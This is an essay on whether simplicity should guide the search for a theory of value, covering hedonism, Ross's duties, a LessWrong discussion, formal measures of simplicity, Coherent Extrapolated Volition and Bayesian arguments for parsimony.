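# Simplicity as a guide in the search for a theory of value, and how candidate theories are refuted

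## The question and where it was argued

A theory of value is a general account of what is good or worth wanting, from which judgements about particular cases follow. Several of the best-known theories fit into a single sentence, and people looking for the correct theory often begin with proposals this short. They disagree about how to treat them. Some think one can dismiss a very short theory at once, because nothing so short could be right. Others think one should work out what the theory implies, find where it goes wrong, and use the error to look for a better theory.

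Suppose a student proposes that only pleasure is good, so that friendship, knowledge and health are worth having only for the pleasure they bring. This is a candidate theory, meaning a theory of value that someone puts forward for testing, whether or not anyone believes it. A friend replies that values can't be that simple. This reply is an example of rejection without testing, which means discarding a theory because of its kind without showing a specific error. The friend objects to the theory's simplicity but doesn't name a case in which it gives the wrong answer.

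### Some theories of value and the terms for discussing them

The student's proposal is close to hedonism. In *Value Theory* (2014), Thomas Hurka calls hedonism the simplest theory of value and defines it as the view that only pleasure is intrinsically good and only pain intrinsically evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains that a thing has intrinsic value when it has value "in itself" or "for its own sake". Money has no intrinsic value, since it is worth having only for what it buys. A hedonist can therefore agree that knowledge is valuable, but only because of the pleasure it leads to.

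Desire satisfactionism, the view that a person's life goes better just when they get what they want, is about as short. Heathwood (2015) writes in *Monism and Pluralism about Value* that it is probably more popular today than hedonism, and that welfare economists often assume it, perhaps because it seems to make welfare easier to measure.

Total utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another when it contains more total well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) describes the underlying idea as "adding up" what is good for each person, and notes that the political philosopher John Rawls attributed it to utilitarians. A total utilitarian also needs an account of well-being, such as hedonism or desire satisfactionism, to specify what is being added up.

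In 1930 the British philosopher W. D. Ross argued that there are several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties, and that no single principle lies behind them all. Such a duty counts in favour of an act, but another duty may outweigh it. For example, the duty to keep a promise to meet someone for lunch is outweighed by the duty to help an injured stranger. The list of duties is an account of right action. Ross had a separate list of goods, which in Heathwood's simplified version has four entries: virtue, innocent and deserved pleasure, the matching of pleasure and pain to virtue and vice, and knowledge.

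Monism is the view that there is one basic value or principle, and pluralism that there are several. PhilPapers' *Value Pluralism*, a short guide in an online index of philosophy, classifies hedonism and utilitarianism as monist and Ross's theory of duty as pluralist. Monists and pluralists agree that many things are useful but disagree about what is basic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) lists relative simplicity as an advantage of monism, since much of the hard work is over once one has found the single value, but adds that monism "may be too simple" to capture the texture of ethical life. The friend's complaint therefore also appears in the professional literature, although there it introduces arguments rather than replacing them.

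Those arguments rely on verdicts, which are judgements about particular real or imagined cases. Philosophers use verdicts as data for or against a theory. Ross, for example, described two universes that contain equal amounts of pleasure, one in which everybody is thoroughly virtuous and one in which everybody is vicious. He expected his readers to think the first universe better. Hedonism implies that the two are equally good, as long as they also contain equal pain. Anyone who shares Ross's verdict therefore has a counterexample to hedonism, a case in which the theory implies something that appears false. Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users pleasant illusions, is a more famous counterexample.

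A pluralist who meets such a case can add virtue to the list of goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a monist can instead choose a different basic value, argue that the apparently separate good leads to the basic one, or accept the unwelcome implication. A one-line theory has to account for a great many verdicts with very little material, so people understandably expect it to fail.

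A search heuristic is a rule of thumb for deciding what to try next, and it can be useful without being evidence of truth. Someone who has lost their keys may check their coat pockets first because it takes five seconds, even if they think the keys are probably at the office. Both "try the simple theory first" and "don't bother with simple theories" are search heuristics.

### The reading-group exchange of March 2016

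Members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, discussed the two heuristics together in March 2016. A group was working through *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an ebook by the forum's best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The thread, *Rationality Reading Group*, covered a part of the book on the obstacles to developing a new theory of value. *Value Theory*, from the online edition at Read the Sequences, says an earlier part is about failed attempts at such theories, so the failure of simple proposals was already familiar to the group.

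The user Gram_Stone began with an objection he had sometimes seen, that simple moral theories are "too neat to do any real work in moral philosophy" and that only a theory that accounts for human messiness will lead to important discoveries. He had an example in mind but declined to link to it, so the view's proponents were not there to defend it.

Gram_Stone thought that the objection closed off a whole approach. He regarded people's occasional failure to do what they most want to do as a flaw in people, and saw no reason for a theory to copy it. One can instead imagine a decision-maker without the flaw and see how far the assumption leads. He also argued that conclusions drawn from premises that look false can be worth a reader's time. In his view, intuitions are not very reliable in this area, so people should do better if they follow arguments for longer than feels natural, provided that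 the arguments are not wrong on their face. Opponents of the premises gain too, because each new deduction gives them another chance to show that the premises are confused.

Another participant, SquirrelInHell, objected to a detail, arguing that a suspicious conclusion should discredit the assumptions behind it, not the other way round. Gram_Stone replied that people disagree about which assumptions are suspicious, and that a bad rule of inference can also produce a suspicious conclusion from good premises.

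SquirrelInHell agreed with Gram_Stone on the main point, and thought the people he described had made the mistake Yudkowsky warns against in the essay "Say Not 'Complexity'". The true answer may well be complex, but assuming so at the start does not help anyone find it. SquirrelInHell advised aiming for simplicity and demanding a good justification for every step away from it. In practice this means examining the simple solution, finding an error in it, and repeating this until errors of that kind stop appearing. What one learns along the way should help in finding the real solution.

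A third commenter disagreed, arguing that the thought "it will not be that simple" can guide the search if people have good reason to expect a complex answer and are strongly tempted to look for answers too simple to be right. It then steers them away from something specific that would not work. The commenter agreed that it is a mistake to add complexity to a theory in the hope that it will start to work, and that "complex" by itself gives almost no guidance, because there are vastly many complex theories with little in common. But the commenter thought there was strong reason to expect complexity in human values, because millions of years of arbitrary contingencies in a complicated environment formed them, and many clever people had already looked for simple answers without finding a good enough one.

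SquirrelInHell suggested that a theory might stay short by taking humans themselves as an input. The third commenter answered that a theory like "what humans value is valuable" is simple only because it does not do what a theory of value should. SquirrelInHell disagreed, pointing out that people can make progress on a framework for combining human values before anyone has finished finding out what those values are.

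Gram_Stone and SquirrelInHell nevertheless reached a compromise. As SquirrelInHell worded it, one may use the rule "simple doesn't work" in this case because there is fairly high confidence that it is true here, but the rule is not a method for finding solutions and is dangerous to use without a sufficient basis. SquirrelInHell also offered a version closer to Gram_Stone's starting point, that considering simple theories can be useful even when they are wrong. Gram_Stone was content to let both lines of research continue.

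The compromise allows rejection on a sufficient basis but doesn't specify what that basis would be. The third commenter also gave two rather different kinds of reasons. The history of human evolution is a reason to expect simple theories to fail even before anyone has tried them. The record of clever people who looked and found nothing is evidence from trials, which exists only because those people did not reject simple theories untested.

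### Three questions

The participants argued about whether a simple theory of value is more likely to be true than a complex one, whether it is a good thing to try first, and whether one may reject it without testing it. They did not always notice when they moved from one question to another.

SquirrelInHell's advice to aim at simplicity is about which theories to try first. One can follow it while thinking that every simple theory is probably false, and SquirrelInHell accepted that simple theories of human values do not work. The third commenter's remarks about evolution are about how likely a theory is to be true. Those remarks alone are not enough to decide where to begin, since an unlikely theory may be quick to test and may teach us something when it fails.

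A side discussion in the thread, about whether the randomness in human choices is always a fault, contains a useful illustration. It has four options whose worth one can only estimate:

| Option | Estimated worth | Uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | −10 | 30 |

Someone who will choose only once should take A, but someone who will choose many times has reason to try B now and then, and occasionally even D, because each try improves the estimates and D could turn out to be far better than it looks. C is less worth trying than D, despite its higher estimate, because it is very unlikely to beat A. The same reasoning applies to theories. One can argue for trying hedonism early because the trial would teach us a lot and take little time and effort, without assuming that hedonism is probably true.

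Rejecting a theory untested goes further than doubting it or leaving it until later. A person may give hedonism one chance in fifty of being right and still think it worth an afternoon to work out what it implies. To justify skipping that work, the person needs to show that the time would do more good elsewhere, even counting what they could have learned from the theory's failure. The third commenter admitted that someone who rejects very simple theories from the start will miss the right one if it is very simple, unless they happen to reach it by trimming down a complicated one.

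### What people value and what is valuable

Partway through the thread, the discussion moved to a more interesting claim about a different subject. Gram_Stone had reported the view that simple theories are too neat to be of any real use in moral philosophy, but the third commenter was defending the view that no very simple theory can account for all of human values. When SquirrelInHell pointed out the difference, the third commenter admitted the change but defended it on the grounds that the original claim, that no simple theory could be useful anywhere in ethics, was obviously wrong and the new one was more interesting.

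The descriptive target is to state what humans value, and the normative target is to state what is actually valuable, regardless of what people value. Gram_Stone had made much the same distinction in his first comment, where he called the study of how humans make moral decisions a separate problem from normative ethics.

The answers can differ. A man promises his dying mother that he will look after a garden nobody else visits. He dislikes gardening, and no one will know whether he kept his word. If most people want him to keep the promise even after learning that it will bring nobody any pleasure, then "people value only pleasure" is false as a description of them, and a survey would be enough to show it.

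The survey would not refute the claim that only pleasure is valuable, because a hedonist can reply that most people are wrong about the garden and try to explain why. Keeping promises usually leads to pleasure or prevents distress, and Heathwood reports an argument that people often mistake very reliable means to a good for things that are good in themselves. This explanation may not succeed, and a hedonist could use it only to defend hedonism as an account of what is valuable, not as an account of what people want.

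The force of the third commenter's argument from evolution also depends on whether the target is descriptive or normative. If a long series of accidents shaped human wants, a one-line description of those wants is unlikely to be accurate, so a researcher trying to describe them has some reason to pass over one-line theories. The argument applies to theories of what is valuable only if what is valuable depends on what human beings are like.

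The LessWrong post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* discusses the thesis that what humans value has no short description. A commenter named Toby suggested that this thesis fits well with anti-realism about morality, because if value depends on the characteristics of humans, as many anti-realists think, it can inherit their complexity. Moral realism, roughly the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, fits more naturally with the expectation that value is simple. These pairings are loose, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that value pluralism does not depend on any particular view about the nature of morality. Toby cited a survey in which 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. Another commenter replied that the gap was much smaller among specialists in the nature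 of morality, at 42.5% to 38.2%. Many anti-realists can treat what most people want as direct evidence against a theory such as hedonism, while a realist needs some further reason to trust it.

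## Kinds of simplicity in a theory of value

The people in the LessWrong thread argued about simple theories without settling what makes a theory simple. They could have meant at least five things by "simple", and a theory can be simple in one sense and complicated in another.

Three theories will serve as examples. One is hedonism. Another, which I will call the five-value theory, counts pleasure, knowledge, friendship, virtue and achievement as good and gives each a weight, so that the value of an outcome is

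V = w₁ · pleasure + w₂ · knowledge + w₃ · friendship + w₄ · virtue + w₅ · achievement.

The last is Ross's list of prima facie duties, which usually has seven entries: keeping promises, making up for wrongs, returning favours, justice, helping others, improving oneself, and not harming others. Ross's list is about right action, so suppose that hedonism and the five-value theory each come with the rule that one should bring about as much good as possible.

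### Five measures

The most obvious measure of simplicity is the number of basic principles. Hedonism and the five-value theory each have one principle of action, and Ross's theory has seven. Principles are not always this easy to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an "and" or an "or" often shows that a principle is really two, but that "respect friendship" is harder to count, because friendship may be several things under one name. Similarly, if "well-being" is shorthand for pleasure, health and a sense of achievement, then a theory on which only well-being is good is not really monist.

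One can also count a theory's basic concepts, the ones it uses without defining them. Philosophers call these the theory's ideology, a term that de Melo (2024), in *The Unbearable Weight of Simplicity in Theory Choice*, takes from the logician W. V. Quine. Hedonism needs the concepts of pleasure, pain and amount. The five-value theory needs those of five goods, amounts and weights, even though it has only one principle. Ross's theory needs the concepts of promises, wrongs, favours, harm and several others, as well as that of one duty outweighing another.

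It can be unclear what to count when judging how simple a theory is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* reports an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober about psychological egoism, the view that people ultimately want only their own benefit. Egoism has fewer kinds of ultimate desire than a view with several basic motives, but it needs more beliefs about causes, such as the belief that helping a friend will pay off later. Hedonism likewise has only one good, but it needs many claims about how friendship, knowledge and promises lead to pleasure.

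Statisticians usually count free parameters, which are the numbers a theory leaves open. A straight line, y = a + bx, has two, and a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², has three. The five-value theory has five weights but only four free parameters, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. Hedonism has none if pleasure and pain share a unit, and one if it needs a rate of exchange between them. Each extra parameter adds some risk of overfitting, which means matching the mistaken verdicts along with the correct ones.

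Ross's list of seven duties has no free parameters, but only because he gave the duties no weights. According to *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, a short online summary, he thought that one must judge each situation separately. Giving the duties fixed weights would add six parameters and still misrepresent Ross, who did not think that the same duty always wins.

A more general measure is description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it and then stops:

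K(x) = the smallest length(p) such that running p gives x.

The simplicity of a theory of value could be measured by the length of the shortest program that takes in descriptions of outcomes and ranks them as the theory does. No general method can calculate this length. However, *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), a paper on AI agents in environments larger than themselves, explains that a search through possible programs can find shorter and shorter ones. One can therefore show that a theory has a short description by producing it, but there is no general way to show that a theory lacks one.

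The number of English words in a theory is a poor guide to the length of a program that states it. "Only pleasure is good" has four words, but a reader already knows roughly what pleasure is, while a program would have to define it. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky imagines asking an AI for a world of worthwhile happiness. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, and then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. A hedonist might accept the wired brain, but still needs a rule for deciding whether the tiny programs feel anything. Nobody has written such a rule, so nobody knows how long a program stating hedonism would be.

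The length also depends on the programming language. A language could have a single symbol for the whole of hedonism or Ross's list. The standard reply is that a program can always translate one language into another, so switching languages changes every length by at most a constant. The constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it can matter more than anything else for short ones. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on the complexity of short sequences, notes that for any given sequence some machine makes its complexity minimal. The reply therefore helps least with short theories, which are the ones people dismiss as too simple.

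Elegance is the hardest of the five kinds to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word for the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles. People also use it more loosely when a great deal follows from very little, as when mathematicians derive many theorems from a few axioms, which is de Melo's example. In this looser sense, hedonism does well, a list of duties with no common source does badly, and the five-value theory is somewhere in between, though there is no numerical measure of this kind of elegance.

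| Measure | Hedonism | Five-value theory | Ross's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles of action | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Basic concepts | About 3 | About 7 | More than 7 |
| Free parameters | 0 or 1 | 4 | 0 stated |
| Description length | Unknown; needs a definition of pleasure | Unknown; needs five definitions and the weights | Undefined until someone specifies how to weigh duties |
| Elegance (a matter of judgement) | High | Middling | Low |

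The five-value theory is simpler than Ross's list in that it has fewer principles, but more complicated in that it states more parameters. Even hedonism has one more parameter than Ross's list if it needs an exchange rate between pleasure and pain.

### Many values with one principle, or the reverse

The number of values and the number of principles can vary independently. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, noticed that the view that we should always produce the most pleasure rests on two claims, that the right act is the one that produces the most good and that only pleasure is good in itself. A person can accept either claim without the other.

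A theory that keeps the first claim and drops the second has many values and one principle. This is ideal utilitarianism, which the PhilPapers guide describes as the view that there are many goods besides pleasure to promote. The five-value theory is an example.

A person can also hold one value and several principles. They might think that only pleasure is good, but that one must also keep promises and share pleasures fairly, even when this reduces the total pleasure. This position is less common than the reverse, but it is consistent. It is monist about what is good and pluralist about what to do, so calling it "simple" without saying more would be misleading.

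Another theory that combines unity with plurality comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who thought that many different things are good but all share a single property of goodness, which has no parts and cannot be defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls him a monist at the foundations and a pluralist at the level of ordinary choices. Moore's single property does not make his theory easier to apply. He also thought that the value of a combination can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, so knowing the value of each good thing would not be enough to work out the total.

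### Short rules with complicated results

A simple theory of value can have complicated results, just as a few pages of chess rules allow a huge variety of games. Hedonism could be such a theory. In a world like ours, anyone trying to produce pleasure has to take account of illness, boredom, friendship and work, and may end up recommending almost as many different things as ordinary morality does. The variety of ordinary moral life is therefore weak evidence against a theory that can be stated in one line, and an opponent still needs a counterexample to refute it.

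The post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* makes this point only in a parenthesis and is mainly about the opposite possibility, that complex values lead to a simple future. Its author, Wei Dai, imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human plus a desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", a substance that exists only to feel pleasure. The alien cares about this far more than anything else, but while it can't do it, it lives much as humans do. If the alien handed its values to a superintelligent AI, the universe would become very uniform.

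Dai suspects that humans may be a little like the alien. Most human desires would be easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy, so the few that keep growing with the available resources might determine what most of the universe looks like. This assumes that the values are added together. If instead one value multiplies another, leaving out the first could make the second worthless.

Yudkowsky gives an example of a rule whose results depend on how much power the agent has. An agent that cares only about happiness and has little power might well promote freedom, because a bit more freedom tends to make people a bit happier. With unlimited power, it would do better by its own standard to create a vast number of brains and set each of them to maximum happiness. In everyday cases, hedonism can therefore look just like a theory that also values freedom, so telling the two apart requires considering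 stranger cases.

### Short processes that generate complicated values

Human values might also be the complicated product of a fairly simple process. A genome is small compared with everything an adult cares about, so whatever it contributes must be compact, and people learn the rest from their surroundings. If we call the inherited part the generator, the lengths are related roughly as follows:

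K(values) ≤ K(generator) + K(environment) + a constant.

A short generator can produce values that take a long time to describe, because the values also depend on the environment, which may take an enormous amount of data to describe. Someone can therefore accept the complexity of value, the thesis that what humans value has no short description, and still hope to find a short account of where human values come from.

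The generator produces particular values only in a particular environment. People in the Stone Age had nearly the same genes as people today and grew up to want rather different things. Anyone who proposes the generator itself as a simple theory of value must therefore choose an environment, and the generator does not justify that choice. Explaining how people came to value something also does not show that it is valuable.

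Yudkowsky considers an extreme case in which the process needs no outside data. Suppose that a very small program, with perhaps 100 internal states, could pick out human values by re-running entire evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it found one similar to humanity. Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program runs, so by that measure human values would be simple. Yudkowsky excludes such programs because they would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would do terrible things to the minds inside them. His thesis is that there is no short description of human values that people could find and acceptably use, which is easier to defend than the claim that no short description exists.

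### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

A short phrase can also refer to something complicated without describing it. "The number on my sister's phone bill" identifies one number exactly but doesn't give its digits. "What humans value" works the same way. The most developed proposal of this kind is in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what goal to give a superintelligent AI.

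Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box A, but he would ask for box B if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's volition. Coherent Extrapolated Volition applies the idea to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would then act where these wishes agree.

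A strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%, so agreement here is not decided by majority vote. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the process should stop safely rather than guess. It could also replace itself entirely if people's improved wishes favored a different procedure. Yudkowsky describes its purpose as "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want".

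Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition because he distrusted short lists of principles. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, he argued, so an AI given ten commandments would ignore everything they left out, even if it understood them perfectly. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton 2010) likewise presents the proposal as an alternative to programming in a specific normative theory. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that a grand unifying theory of what to care about exists, but he said the procedure would find one if some chain of moral reasoning for it would convince everyone who listened with an open mind.

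SquirrelInHell had this proposal in mind when suggesting, in the *Rationality Reading Group* thread, a theory that takes humans as an input. The third commenter thought such a theory avoids the job, and denied that Coherent Extrapolated Volition is a counterexample to the claim that no very simple theory can account for all of human values.

The third commenter seems right about that claim. Hedonism immediately implies an answer about Ross's two universes, but nobody can say what Coherent Extrapolated Volition implies until someone finds out what billions of people would want after much reflection. The procedure is not short either. Yudkowsky writes that the AI takes in knowledge of Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces an account of his volition, and that complicated step makes up most of the procedure. Yudkowsky's later definition of complexity of value allows for this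 case, since it concerns what an AI would need to contain if it could not look at humans any further, so he can hold both views without contradiction.

SquirrelInHell still had a point, because the procedure includes choices that people can dispute before anyone knows the results, such as whose wishes count, how far to idealise them, and what to do when they conflict. But these choices concern how to consult people. They yield a theory of value only if one adds that whatever people would want on reflection is valuable, which a moral realist may well deny. Yudkowsky does not add this, and writes that the output would have no moral authority and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match.

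### Which comparisons survive

Someone could object that simplicity is useless for comparing theories because there is no neutral way to measure it. De Melo argues that an objective measure is hard to find, and that we have no way to decide whether a short list of entities matters more than a short list of concepts. Measuring description length does not solve the problem, since someone has to choose the language in which the theories are described. *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020) points out that choosing the simplest language already requires a measure of simplicity.

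The objection is strong, but some comparisons do not depend on the choice. If one theory has all of another's commitments and more, the other is more parsimonious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a sufficient condition for theories about what exists, and it also applies to lists of goods. A theory with pleasure as its only good has a shorter list than one with pleasure and virtue, however one counts. But the condition is strict. Ross's own list of goods includes innocent and deserved pleasure rather than all pleasure, so one can't obtain it by adding to the hedonist's list.

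A similar comparison works when one theory is a special case of another. Every straight line is a parabola with c set to zero. Similarly, the five-value theory ranks outcomes by pleasure alone if every weight except the first is zero, so it allows every ranking that the simpler theory allows, and others.

Theories whose description lengths differ greatly also keep their order when the language changes. Suppose that switching between two languages changes any length by at most c. If one theory is longer than another by more than 2c in the first language, it is also longer in the second, because the switch can shorten the longer theory by at most c and lengthen the shorter one by at most c. If c is 1,000 bits, theories of 300 and 900 bits might swap order, but theories of 300 and 5,000 bits could not. This holds only for languages whose lengths differ by at most c, and someone who invents a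 language to favour one theory can make c as large as they like.

None of these tests settles whether the five-value theory is simpler than Ross's list, because neither theory contains the other and nobody knows the length of either. Anyone who prefers one for its simplicity has to say which kind of simplicity they mean and why it should count.

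## Whether a simple theory of value is more likely to be true

People who prefer a simple theory of value often treat its simplicity as evidence for it, and seldom explain why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early modern writers defended the preference for simple theories on theological grounds, while its defenders today use probability and statistics. Isaac Newton thought truth is found in simplicity because God does everything as simply as possible. Qu (2023), in *Hume on Theoretical Simplicity*, finds similar reasoning in Leibniz and Malebranche. Someone who doesn't share their theology needs another reason to expect the truth about value to be simple, or an argument for preferring simple theories that doesn't assume it is.

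In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao offers an argument that doesn't require it. He adapts the argument from the philosophy of science. Sober gives a simple example in *Ockham's Razors* (2015), in which two students hand in the same essay, word for word. The match is what one would expect if they wrote it together, but an incredible coincidence if they worked separately. Unless there was overwhelming reason beforehand to think they worked separately, they probably collaborated. This explanation is also simpler, since it has one cause instead of two.

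### Zhao's argument

Injuring people is wrong, and so are breaking promises and failing to return a kindness. A pluralist like Ross explains each of these facts with a separate duty. A monist might explain them all with one feature of the acts, such as that they typically cause suffering. Zhao first assumes that both explanations fit all the moral facts, and asks how likely those facts would be if each explanation were true.

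Suppose there are n possible duties, and all we know is that morality consists of many separate duties. Each of the n might be real or not, so there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of moral fact, and only one matches the actual pattern. Now suppose instead that a single feature makes acts wrong, and that there are m features it could be. That allows only m patterns, one of which matches. If the patterns are equally likely, then

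P(facts | many duties) = 1/2ⁿ

P(facts | one feature) = 1/m.

Bayes' rule says how to combine these likelihoods with what one believed beforehand:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (likelihood on one feature ÷ likelihood on many duties).

With ten possible duties and twenty possible features, the likelihoods are 1/1024 and 1/20, and the ratio is about 51. Someone who strongly expected morality to be complicated, and so gave the one-feature hypothesis odds of 1 to 100, should now give it odds of about 1 to 2. Its probability rises from about 1% to about 34% without any assumption that morality is simple.

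The result depends heavily on the number of duties. Ross's seven duties allow only 128 patterns, so the ratio is 6.4 and the odds improve from 1:100 to about 1:16.

Although Zhao writes about duties, one can make the same argument about goods, with knowledge, friendship and so on in place of the wrong acts. But the facts need careful wording, because a hedonist can explain why knowledge is good by the pleasure it brings, whereas hedonism contradicts the claim that knowledge is good in itself. The argument therefore has to start from facts that both sides accept, and much of the dispute between monists and pluralists is about what the facts are.

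### Testing the premises

The figure of 1/1024 treats each duty as the toss of a fair coin. Pluralists have no reason to accept this. Ross thought that the basic duties are self-evident to a mature person who considers them carefully, as mathematical axioms are. Someone who agrees will hardly think that injuring people was as likely to be permissible as wrong. If each of the ten duties has a probability p of being real, the likelihood on the pluralist hypothesis is p¹⁰, and the result changes quickly:

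| Probability of each duty (p) | Likelihood on many duties | Ratio in favour of one feature | Odds on one feature, starting from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 51 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 8.3 | 1 to 12 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 1.8 | 1 to 56 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.47 | 1 to 215 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.14 | 1 to 697 |

Above about 0.74, the facts favour pluralism. A monist can make a similar adjustment, because the twenty features need not be equally likely either. If suffering had a one in two chance of being the relevant feature, every ratio in the table would be ten times as large. Both adjustments are reasonable, but their proper size is hard to judge, because anyone estimating these probabilities already knows which acts people condemn.

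The calculation also assumes that the duties are independent. If the ten duties fall into three groups, and the duties in each group are either all real or all unreal, there are only eight possible patterns. The pluralist likelihood is then 1/8, which is higher than 1/20. A monist can fairly ask why the duties in a group go together, and will suspect that a deeper principle explains it. But each such principle might cover only one group, which would leave three principles instead of one.

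Another difficulty is that people choose the features after seeing the moral facts, rather than listing twenty in advance and then discovering that one fits. If philosophers searched through a thousand features to find one that fits, m should be 1,000, and the advantage disappears. Every pattern also has an artificial feature that fits it, such as "being an injury, a broken promise or an unreturned kindness". Counting all of these gives 1,024 features for ten duties, as many as there are pluralist patterns. Zhao's argument must therefore count only reasonably natural features, and a pluralist can ask what justifies that restriction.

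Pluralists can also fit their theory to the facts after seeing them. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, returns to the two students and considers the hypothesis that they worked separately and happened to produce identical essays. This hypothesis makes the match certain, so its likelihood is as high as that of collaboration. Similarly, a pluralist theory that names exactly the ten duties we observe has a likelihood of 1. The usual reply is that such a theory was much less probable to begin with. If there are 1,024 equally likely lists, the right one starts with 1/1024 of the probability of pluralism as a whole, so the pluralist gains nothing by being specific.

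Zhao's simple version also takes the moral facts as known, but in practice we have only verdicts, some of which may be wrong. Suppose that people judge all ten acts to be wrong, and that each verdict has the same chance of being correct, independently of the others. Suppose also that the best of the twenty features fits all the verdicts or misses one or two, and that the other nineteen fit so badly that we can ignore them. If each duty is again a coin toss, any set of ten verdicts has a probability of 1/1024 on the pluralist hypothesis, however reliable the verdicts are. The table shows the factor by which the verdicts multiply the odds on the one-feature hypothesis.

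| Chance that a verdict is correct | Best feature fits all ten | Misses one | Misses two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 46 | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 90% | 18 | 2.0 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

If verdicts are 90% reliable, a simple theory can still be favored overall when it conflicts with one of them, but not when it conflicts with two. Whether simplicity can make up for counterexamples therefore depends on how many there are, and one-line theories of value tend to have more than two.

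Zhao concludes that the choice depends on how strongly simplicity points to truth, how much one expected complexity beforehand, and how far one trusts ordinary moral judgements. He uses this to explain disagreements among moral realists. Naturalists, who think that ethics describes part of the natural world, tend to like unified theories and to expect simple explanations, which non-naturalists have less reason to expect. Ross and his fellow intuitionist H. A. Prichard were very confident in ordinary judgements and, as one would predict, mostly tried to organise rather than overturn them.

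Zhao adds that, roughly, a realist should favour simple, revisionary theories if and only if they expect the truth to be simple or lack high confidence in ordinary judgements. The bottom row of the table suggests that distrust of ordinary judgements helps a simple theory only if one already had some reason to take it seriously. When verdicts are only 70% reliable, a conflict with them counts less against a simple theory, but a perfect fit also counts very little in its favour. Someone who starts at 100 to 1 against the theory should therefore stay close to those odds.

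### Whether the reasons carry over from science

Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, doubts that philosophers can borrow the preference for simple theories from science. Zhao cites him as a realist who thinks that many moral intuitions may be false and need revision, so he isn't trying to protect common-sense morality. Huemer objects that philosophers appeal to simplicity without asking why it works in science, and he examines four possible explanations.

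One argument for trusting simplicity is its track record in science. Scientists prefer simple theories and have been very successful, so the preference is probably reliable. Huemer replies that philosophy has nothing like the agreed results and successful predictions of science. He adds that a track record doesn't explain why simplicity works, and that without an explanation we can't tell whether it should work elsewhere.

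Another explanation is that complexity has a minimum but no maximum. Suppose that the true theory has complexity 1, 2, 3 or any higher number. The probabilities must add up to 1:

P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + … = 1.

The probabilities of candidate theories must approach zero as complexity increases. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet this condition, but so do probabilities that rise at first and peak at a complexity of 3.

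Huemer also considers the possibility that complex theories are more numerous, so that each gets a smaller share of the probability. He points out that people who think simple theories tend to be more probable need not think that the world is simple. With twenty candidate goods, there are 20 theories on which exactly one thing is good and 15,504 on which exactly five things are. Even if the true theory is 100 times as likely to have five goods as one, an average one-good theory is nearly eight times as probable as an average five-good theory. So one can consistently believe that value is probably complex and that hedonism is more probable than any particular list of five goods.

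This matters for the quarrel in the reading group, because "values are complex" and "this simple theory is more likely than that complex one" can both be true. The comparison with an average list has limits, though. Ross didn't choose his goods at random, and a list that many careful people find plausible deserves much more than an average share of the probability.

Huemer thinks the most promising explanation is the one Zhao uses, that a simple theory usually allows fewer possible observations and so gets more support when its predictions come true. He gives the example of a lamp and a computer that go off at the same moment. A power failure is the better explanation because it would make them go off together, whereas a burnt-out bulb and a separate computer crash could have happened at any two times. But if someone leaves both switched on, goes to Hawaii for six months and finds them off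 on returning, two separate faults are more likely. Each fault could have happened at any time in those six months, whereas a power failure would have to be happening around the time of the return. The power failure is still the simpler explanation, but its simplicity gives it no extra support.

Huemer applies the four explanations to the dispute over whether universals such as redness exist, and to the dispute between physicalists, who think that mental states depend entirely on physical states, and dualists, who deny it. He finds that none of the explanations gives the simpler side an advantage in either dispute. For example, physicalism and dualism can both fit whatever correlations scientists find between brains and minds. He allows that simplicity might count in other philosophical disputes.

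The case for preferring simpler theories seems stronger for theories of value than for Huemer's two examples. A theory of value can have one basic good, two, three and so on without limit, so these theories form a series of increasing complexity, unlike the positions in the dispute about minds and brains. Hedonism also makes definite claims about cases, and Ross's two universes show that people can disagree with those claims.

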